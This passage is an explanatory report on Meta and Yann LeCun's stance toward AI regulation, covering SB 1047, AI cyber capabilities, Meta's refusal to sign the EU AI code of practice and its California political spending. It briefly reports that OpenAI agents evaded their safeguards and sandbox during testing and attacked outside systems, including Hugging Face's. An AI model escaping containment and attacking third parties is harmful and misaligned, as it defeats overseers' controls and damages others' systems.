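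LeCun tended to treat two claims as one: that large language models (LLMs) would never reach human-level intelligence, and that they were not dangerous. The first may well be correct, though the question is still open. He repeated it in 2025, saying that nobody would get there "just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). But a model does not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. LeCun himself told the Senate that deep learning, the method behind these models, had produced "superhuman performance" on fairly narrow tasks, although no machine could yet learn as efficiently as an animal. A cat understands the physical world far better than a language model does but can't find a flaw in a bank's software, and that narrow skill may be all an attacker needs.

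His doubts about human-level intelligence are more relevant to loss of control than to other risks, since a system that plans poorly and learns slowly is less likely to escape human control permanently. SB 1047's definition of critical harm was much broader and included harm from weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

### The dispute with Hinton

LeCun and Hinton took opposite sides over SB 1047 in September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. They warned that powerful models could make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. Hinton endorsed the letter. The next day, according to VentureBeat, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a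 "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

Inexperience was an odd explanation for Hinton's view, since he had won the same prize as LeCun for the same line of work. LeCun's remarks about slow progress also answered only part of the letter from employees, who were worried about weapons and cyberattacks. A model could help with those long before it matched a human being. Supporters of the bill were still making a forecast, though, and in 2024 neither side could show that it was right. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a letter in which three leading AI researchers and a legal scholar said the risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades".

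### What the models could do by 2026

Better evidence about hacking emerged over the next two years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack in which, it said, AI had done most of the work with almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder. Some caution was justified because Anthropic was reporting on its own investigation and sells closed models, but we can't tell from its motive whether the attack happened as it described.

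The next dispute was over Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 after saying that the model had found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 April LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as NewsX (2026) reports. He was responding to the security company Aisle, which had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the same analysis, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw no reason to think Mythos was unique and found it unclear how big an advance the new models were. On the other side, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* points to a set of tasks that no AI model could complete before April 2025.

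If Aisle was right, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but the ability to find software flaws was also cheaper and more widespread. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are too limited to be dangerous. It would instead support the argument that releasing one more such model adds little risk, which would have been a stronger argument for LeCun to make.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around their safeguards during testing and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. LeCun told Fortune that such incidents did not worry him. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports him as saying in the interview that the agents had done what they were told, that OpenAI had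 designed their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) terribly, and that such incidents were entirely preventable.

Agents that can escape through holes in a sandbox and break into another company's systems are plainly capable of harm, even if he is right about the cause. Safety rules are also usually meant to stop preventable accidents.

LeCun's premise that AI models are weak no longer holds for cyberattacks. The incidents above involved closed models, but according to NDTV, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The gap in hacking ability may not match the gap on benchmarks, but if it does, people could be downloading a model as capable as the April version of Mythos by the spring of 2027.

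Biological risk is harder to judge. An evaluator can have a model attack a practice network, but can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen and see whether the model helps. Evaluators have to rely on written questions or harmless laboratory work, and a novice may still be unable to make a pathogen with help from a model that answers expert questions well. LeCun's doubts are more defensible here, but they are not evidence that a model is safe. A developer would still need to test a model to find out whether those doubts applied to it.

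### Open releases, and who gains from fear

In June 2024 LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also warned that open-source AI was essential to start-ups and to university researchers who study large models. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote, according to Lovely. In his post of 12 July he said the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

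Part of LeCun's argument is sound. Training a leading model costs so much that, as he told the Senate, only large companies could do it, so academics who want to study such a model's inner workings depend on a few companies choosing to publish. But his posts, like Sherman's letter, gave no good evidence that SB 1047 would have stopped companies from publishing safe models.

He had also told the senators that not every model "can or should be open". Someone then has to decide which ones should be, and testing a model before release is an obvious way to inform that decision. Bengio similarly wrote that he had always supported open source but did not see it as an end in itself. Both men saw limits to openness, and they mainly disagreed about whether the law should have any part in setting them.

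LeCun has accused rivals of exploiting fear since at least the October 2023 interview, in which he said that they wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Later that month he named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He repeated the charge on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that open models would become illegal and "*he* would stay in control".

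Companies with closed models do stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, but their conduct has been less consistent than LeCun's theory predicts. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although some of their employees signed the September letter supporting it. In July 2026 both companies joined Meta in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

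### Did LeCun speak for Meta?

LeCun spoke for Meta only occasionally, and was milder when he did. He told the Senate in 2023 that his work at the company did not involve developing products or policies. When Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta could support a bill on testing algorithms for bias, LeCun offered to put him in touch with the colleagues who dealt with legislation. In his written testimony, he accused no competitors. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and he praised the White House's voluntary commitments, which Meta had joined.

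Sherman's letter on SB 1047 and LeCun's posts overlapped mainly on open releases and start-ups. Sherman's other reported objections, about missing standards and liability for other people's conduct, did not depend on language models being harmless. Meta can still make those objections after Mythos, but LeCun's argument that the models were too limited to be dangerous is now much weaker. That argument would also have been awkward for Meta to adopt, because in January 2024 Zuckerberg had made artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, a central goal. When he opposed an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, he argued that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent over safety concerns.

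LeCun announced his departure in November 2025 and left at the end of the year, after twelve years at Meta. The company would remain a partner of his new venture, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Meta had recently reorganised its AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with its own chief scientist (SiliconANGLE, 2025). LeCun later said that staying had become "politically difficult" (The Decoder). He thought Meta was too focused on catching up with ChatGPT and its rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). These were disagreements about research, and neither account mentions regulation as a reason for leaving.

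LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised €1 billion in early 2026. It is developing world models, which learn from video and sensor data as well as text and predict what will happen after an action. In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that people should not listen to AI chief executives because they had "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). LeCun now has an interest too, since AMI Labs is betting that language models are a dead end.

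Commercial interest does not explain everything he has said since leaving Meta. In June 2026 he condemned the US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, even though both are closed models from the company he criticises most. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at a trade fair in Paris. Some news outlets, including NewsX, were still calling him Meta's chief AI scientist in April 2026, but his statements since the end of 2025 are not evidence of the company's position.

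## Why did Meta refuse to sign the EU code of practice?

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission had published eight days earlier. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as writing, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He claimed the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he cited no clause to support either claim.

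Kaplan also warned that the code would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on it. In a longer extract from the post, published by TipRanks, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". They mainly wanted the Act's rules to start later, so their letter does little to support his claims about the code.

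The AI Act had been EU law since 2024 and would bind Meta whether or not it signed the code, so Meta could not hope to defeat it outright, as it could with SB 1047. Kaplan's case against signing therefore depends on what the code would have added to Meta's existing duties.

### What the Act requires without the code

Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators, provide information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

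Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ threshold belongs to this class, though the developer can contest this. The developer of such a model must also:

- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
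- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act itself makes evaluation binding, but Article 55 does not specify who must carry it out. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, says models should be evaluated particularly before they first go on the market, and that the testing can be internal or external, as appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Under the Act alone, Meta has to test any of its models that pose systemic risk, but it has a good argument that its own staff can do all the testing.

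### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the two documentation duties, on the theory that anyone can already inspect what they publish. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Discussing Meta's Muse models in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) likewise says that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

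The largest Llama 3.1 model was over the threshold, so publishing its weights did not reduce Meta's duties under the Act. Training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, if it used the same amount of text as the largest model. Whether a model of that size is exempt depends on its licence.

The Commission published guidelines on this on the same day as Kaplan's statement. In the Commission's view, an open-source licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, although it may include reasonable safety restrictions. The guidelines rule out licences that impose extra conditions on users above a certain size. Llama's licence does this by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 terms also withheld rights to multimodal models (those that handle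 images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU.

Under the Commission's interpretation, Llama has open weights but is not open source, so even the smaller models do not qualify for the exemption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The licence probably had little to do with the dispute over testing. It affects paperwork for smaller models, but large models must be evaluated whatever their licence.

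### The code's rules on outside evaluators

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter's drafters included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what would have followed if Meta had signed the code and then built a model more capable than any it had assessed before.

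Signing the code would have required Meta to finish its safety framework at least two weeks before release. Its own evaluators would have had to look for each kind of systemic risk, using fine-tuning and other techniques at least as good as those of a plausible attacker. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations.

Meta would also have had to bring in qualified evaluators who did not depend on it financially or otherwise. It would have had to give them adequate time and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Meta could have avoided this external evaluation in two situations.

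One is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published, or a full assessment must have found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think it too dangerous. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not create a materially different danger. Meta could probably have used Llama 3.1 as the reference for another model of similar ability, but not for one intended to catch up with OpenAI's best.

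The other exception applies when the developer looks for evaluators early and can't find any who are qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as looking. The developer may then release the model without external evaluation, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This could happen fairly often, given the shortage of qualified people outside the companies.

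If Meta had finished a public call before starting a 20-day evaluation, the two steps would have taken eight weeks. That delay matters in a fast-moving market, but a company that planned ahead could run the call while still training the model.

Meta, rather than the evaluators, would have decided whether a model's risks were acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. It could not have released a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. By the day of release, it would have sent its reasons and any available external reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The code allows the main report to arrive up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Unlike the American AI Security Act, the code does not require the company to submit the model to a government agency and wait before releasing it.

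The code went further than SB 1047 on external evaluation but did not require official approval. An early draft suggested the AI Office itself as one of the testers, according to The Decoder, but the final text left that out.

Other terms would have affected Meta more than rivals that don't release their models' weights. The code requires safeguards to be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the company distributes the model. It suggests withholding the weights at first as one measure. If the risks become unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", which it can't do for copies already downloaded.

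In other places the code is easier on open models. Once a company has published a model's weights, it no longer has to protect them against theft. Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access after release, which a public download partly achieves. (They would still need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which a company may not have published.)

### Does the code create legal uncertainty?

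Kaplan had a point about the wording. The code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, "appropriate" safeguards and a sufficient safety margin. Its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company could do everything its competitors do and still fall short. Signatories also agree that anyone interpreting the code should focus on its purpose, which makes it harder for them to rely on the literal text.

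Following the code also does not guarantee compliance with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, although *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance. Meta could have signed, followed every measure and still faced a dispute with the AI Office over compliance.

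The uncertainty would have been greatest for an open model with dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning can remove such a model's refusals, so it is unclear what safeguards would count as "sufficiently robust". The company probably should not publish the model, or should not publish it yet. Weak refusals would matter much less for a model without dangerous capabilities.

These complaints are reasonable, but they don't explain why Meta was better off without the code. The Act is even vaguer, and the drafters wrote the code to fill its gaps. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies get when they prove compliance by other methods. The Commission's *General FAQ* also acknowledges that signatories may need time to put all the measures in place.

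Some of the uncertainty comes from the Act's own threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a statement published with the code, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find another way to identify the most advanced models. Meta might share that concern, but the threshold applies to its models whether or not it signs the code.

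Kaplan's argument would be stronger if it were about flexibility rather than uncertainty. A signatory makes dozens of specific promises that a regulator can check, while a non-signatory answers only for the Act's broad duties and can choose how to meet them. A company with good lawyers may prefer a vague duty to a precise promise.

### Does the code go beyond the Act?

This claim is stronger, at least for some clauses. Kaplan did not name any, so the table lists the ones he most likely meant.

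| Term in the code | Nearest duty in the Act | Does it support Kaplan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External evaluation before release, with two exceptions | Evaluation, with external testing mentioned only in a recital | Yes, this is the best candidate |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, and no retaliation against them | No express duty | Yes |
| Clear responsibility for risk at board level, and a healthy "risk culture" | No express duty | Partly; companies can arrange this in different ways |
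| First reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report without undue delay | Weakly; it puts a number on an existing duty |
| Steps to prevent output that infringes copyright | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Arguably |

The code makes external evaluation the normal practice for a more capable model, while the recital lists it as one option. A lawyer could defend the rule as a sensible way to meet the duty to evaluate by state-of-the-art methods, since a company has an interest in passing its own tests. But Article 55 does not expressly require external evaluation, and a company that reads the Act narrowly could fairly call the rule an addition.

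The code's rules on access after release also give researchers useful protections that are more specific than anything in the Act. Under the code, a company can't normally block an evaluator from publishing findings for more than 30 business days, and it can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the agreed rules.

The claim that the code goes "far beyond" the AI Act is harder to justify. Most of the safety chapter describes how to meet requirements already in Article 55: identify risks, test for them, reduce them, secure the model and report incidents. Samwald and colleagues list the articles and recitals behind each commitment. Meta was also free not to sign the code, so the extra terms imposed nothing on it directly.

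Meta was perhaps concerned that the code would not stay voluntary in practice, and later events lend this some support. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies, by August 2026, to have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his summary and not the office's wording, but his firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he was well placed to see the requests. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines had already suggested that a non-signatory compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences. If regulators use the code as the standard for everyone, its extra terms affect Meta even without a signature, and refusing to sign would have gained the company little beyond the right to argue for alternatives.

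### Copyright, personal data and Meta's earlier complaints

Meta's earlier disputes with the EU were mainly about issues other than testing. In July 2024 the company said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It attributed the problem to privacy law, particularly whether it could train on European users' posts, rather than to the AI Act.

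In September 2024, Zuckerberg joined the heads of Spotify, Ericsson and other companies in an open letter calling for regulatory certainty on AI. They complained that data protection authorities had made inconsistent decisions, and asked for clear rules that would let them train on European data. Kaplan's phrase "legal uncertainties" echoed that letter, but the uncertainty in 2024 was about which data a company could use, not what its tests had to show.

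Meta began criticizing the code itself in early 2025, while it was still being drafted. In February, Kaplan called the draft requirements unworkable and technically infeasible. Kroet notes that the company had accused the Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose models. These criticisms were broad enough to cover testing, copyright and much else.

Copyright may well have contributed to Meta's refusal. French publishers and authors had sued the company in Paris in March 2025, alleging that it had trained models on their books without permission. According to UGGC Avocats, the code's copyright chapter would have committed Meta to respect rights holders' refusals, act against infringing output and set up a complaints service. A company facing such a lawsuit would have reason to avoid new written promises about copyright.

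But copyright alone does not explain the refusal. On 31 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business, it considered the other rules harmful to innovation. Meta could have done the same but has not. Either it also objected to something in the safety chapter, or it wanted to put political pressure on the EU by rejecting the whole code. Kaplan's opening line about Europe's "wrong path" fits the second explanation, and his reference to model developers and frontier AI fits both. His statement does not show how much external evaluation influenced the decision.

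### Who signed

Most of Meta's main competitors signed the whole code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the original 26 companies, and Anthropic is also a signatory. The French company Mistral signed too, although it publishes model weights and had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not among the 28 full signatories on the Commission's list in April 2026 or the 21 in September. The names that disappeared between those dates belonged to small organisations, not leading developers.

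### What the refusal changed

Refusing to sign didn't change Meta's legal duties, but the company has to find its own way to show the Commission that it meets them. It also lost some goodwill. Kroet reported at the time that non-signatories could expect more inspections, and UGGC Avocats also expected stricter checks.

For a new frontier model, Meta would have to persuade the AI Office that its own evaluation method was good enough. It could rely entirely on internal tests and argue that Article 55 allows this. The office might accept that argument or ask why Meta had left out a step that its competitors had agreed to. No public decision has settled whether internal tests alone are enough.

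The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This covers Llama 3.1 and the Llama 4 models released in April 2025. The Muse models came later, so the duties apply to them from the day Meta offers them in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The general-purpose rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer.

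Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion, 3% would be nearly $5 billion. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the Commission's draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

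The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, by Mätzler's account. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th.) Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, monitoring after release and how much access they gave to external evaluators. The last question is relevant to the clause Meta had most reason to dislike, and shows that the Commission cares about external evaluation in practice. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

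Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not at first say who had received the requests. In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She did not name Meta. In August, Euractiv had asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

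Meta's absence from the companies Virkkunen named proves little. She said the Commission had not sent requests to some developers because it was already in close contact with them, and Meta could be one of those. Meta could also have received a request that nobody has made public. The two companies she named had both signed the code, and both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Signing did not protect them from questions, and recent incidents seem to have mattered more than who had signed.

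The Commission did act against Meta over AI in June 2026, but under competition law. It ordered Meta to let rival chatbots operate on WhatsApp for free while it investigated, Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports. The case concerns access to WhatsApp, not model evaluation.

By early December 2026, no fine or formal case against Meta under the AI Act had become public. Its newest models could still provide the first real test of its position. In October, Meta announced Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). It is keeping that model closed, although it has published the weights of the less advanced Muse Spark Open (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A model as capable as Meta claims would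 almost certainly count as having systemic risk if the company offered it in the EU. Meta would then have to satisfy the AI Office that its evaluation met Article 55 without being able to rely on the code.

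## What was Meta's political spending in California for?

In August 2025, a month after refusing to sign the EU code, Meta announced a super PAC to influence state elections in California, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. By contrast, an individual can give a candidate for the Legislature at most $5,900 per election, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

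Meta both funds and runs the committee. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names two company executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, as its leaders. At the launch, a Meta spokesperson said that Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger California's lead in technology, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. The committee would back candidates of any party who agreed with Meta's technology platform, which called for progress in AI, letting parents decide about their children's safety online, and American leadership in technology.

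Meta had good reason to take an interest in the 2026 elections. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but he could not run again, and his successor might sign a similar bill.

### Which committees were Meta's?

News reports in February 2026 said that Meta had put $65 million into super PACs. Only $20 million of that went to the California committee, though some reports described all of it as money for California. According to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026), the other $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states. Meta had not said which states it would choose. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, manages the project with a Democratic consulting firm, TechStory reports.

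Some of the money soon went elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes two newer Meta committees, one for Republicans and one for Democrats, and says spending was about to begin in Texas and Illinois. It gives $65 million as the total for all four committees, so the newer two probably drew on the $45 million.

Meta also shares a committee, California Leads, with Google. The two companies gave it $5 million each in 2025, and its only other funder that year was the venture capital firm SV Angel. Because the money is pooled, nobody can say which of the committee's adverts Meta paid for.

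Leading the Future is often mentioned alongside Meta's committees, but it is a separate network that focuses on congressional elections. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million and then backed out of a planned second gift of the same size, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Brockman said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. Grow California, another large spender in the state's 2026 elections, got most of its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper.

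### How much did Meta spend?

Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). More than $25 million of this went to 44 political committees. Meta also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010. Those two sums make up the total, so it seems to exclude another $1.2 million that Meta gave to non-profits at the request of Newsom and other California officials.

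The company took back $25 million of its election money during the summer of 2026, according to the Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which cites the New York Times. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

The table separates the 2025 payments from what happened in 2026. The figures for candidates come from two Los Angeles Times articles, *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions* (2026) and *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026).

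| Date | Payment | Amount | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Meta to its California committee | $20 million | CalMatters |
| August 2025 | Meta to the California Democratic Party | $150,000 | CalMatters |
| August 2025 | Meta to 20 sitting legislators from both parties | Up to $5,900 each | CalMatters |
| September 2025 | Meta to the American Technology Excellence Project, for several states | $45 million | Freeman |
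| During 2025 | Meta to California Leads | $5 million | CalMatters |
| During 2025 | Meta's lobbying of California officials | At least $4.6 million | CalMatters |
| July and August 2026 | Refunds to Meta from the American Technology Excellence Project | $22 million | The Daily Beast |
| August 2026 | Refund to Meta from the California committee | $3 million | The Daily Beast |
| By early September 2026 | Support for Xavier Becerra, candidate for governor | Nearly $1.2 million | Los Angeles Times |
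| 2026 elections | California committee's spending on five candidates for the Legislature | $2.6 million | Los Angeles Times |

The California committee spent almost nothing in its first few months. It still had $19.7 million at the start of 2026, according to Freeman. Meta's net contribution after the refund was $17 million. The committee spent about $3.8 million on Becerra and the five legislative candidates, less than a quarter of that. It may have had other costs, such as polling and staff, but its known spending on candidates was far smaller than February's headlines suggested.

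California Leads spent much more, about $17 million, on legislative races. It started 2026 with a little over $9.5 million, so its donors must have added roughly $7 million during the year.

Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, about $900,000 less than in the same period of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This is separate from its political spending in California.

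All these sums are small for Meta. Its revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so it earned the committee's original $20 million in less than an hour. A company might spend that much to defeat a law it feared, or just to stay on good terms with lawmakers.

### Who won?

Becerra, a Democrat and former US health secretary, was the most prominent candidate to benefit from Meta's money. He advanced from the June primary and won the governorship in November; JawaPos' *Silicon Valley Gelontorkan USD 425 Juta untuk Gagalkan Pajak Miliarder di California* (2026) calls him governor-elect. Meta can't claim much credit, because it gave about 2.5% of the $48.8 million that donors had put into his campaign and the outside groups supporting it by early September. He was also running against a Republican in a state where Democratic voters outnumber Republicans by nearly two to one. His spokesman said Becerra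 would not weigh donations when making policy. Meta declined to comment on its contributions.

The committee spent its $2.6 million on five Democrats running for the Legislature. At least three won: Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea in the Assembly, and Scott Sakakihara in the Senate. Most of the money went to Sakakihara, a former executive at the data-analysis company Palantir.

California Leads had mixed results. Several of its Democrats won, but at least three of its Republicans lost, including a sitting senator, Tony Strickland.

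The fiercest contest involving Meta's money was the June primary in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her campaign's polling. From 9 April to the primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of that came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting her. She lost, and told the Los Angeles Times that the money was "absolutely" the reason. Her explanation is fairly plausible, since outside spending against her was 18 times the spending for her, although losing candidates often blame money.

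*Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (Smith, 2026) called Big Tech the clear loser of the primaries two days after the vote, while officials were still counting ballots. KQED's early assessment, *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*, found that most of the industry's preferred candidates had fallen short, with some notable exceptions.

The industry looked stronger by November. At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million, by the Los Angeles Times' count. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats nationally, and some of the nine would have won anyway. Money probably mattered most where two Democrats ran against each other, as in District 67.

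Such spending could also backfire. Grow California spent millions against Jackie Elward, a progressive candidate for the Assembly who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". She was leading a week after the election, when the Los Angeles Times published its article. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, said the spending had made her better known, and that voters' dislike of tech money had extended to her opponent, even though he disavowed the spending.

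### What SB 53 requires

The Legislature was finishing SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, while Meta was setting up its committee. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, a revenue threshold Meta easily exceeds.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would concern it and how it would respond. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

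SB 53 does not require developers to have their models tested by outsiders. A developer has to disclose what role outside evaluators played, but it may disclose that they played none. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and the law does not repeat SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

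Meta and OpenAI reportedly lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it. After Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced AI regulation.

Rob Sherman objected to SB 1047 over missing standards and liability for what strangers do with a model. Neither objection does much to explain the lobbying, since SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and penalises developers for failing to publish, report or keep their promises, rather than for harm done with a modified copy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

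Sherman's complaint about different rules in different places still applies to SB 53. The Decoder attributes Meta's election spending to the same worry, that each state would write its own AI law. That is a reasonable concern for a company that operates in every state, but it applies equally to mild and strict laws, and to rules unrelated to testing.

Meta's praise for the law is weak evidence of its real view, since companies often stop opposing a law once it has passed. But the praise does make it harder for Meta to argue that publishing a safety framework is an unreasonable burden.

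### Was the money about testing models?

The known statements and reported filings do not link Meta's political spending in California to pre-release evaluation. The launch statement was a general complaint about regulation. In 2026 Meta told CalMatters that it wanted to help elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry", an even broader goal. Campaign filings record who paid whom, but not which bill a donor had in mind.

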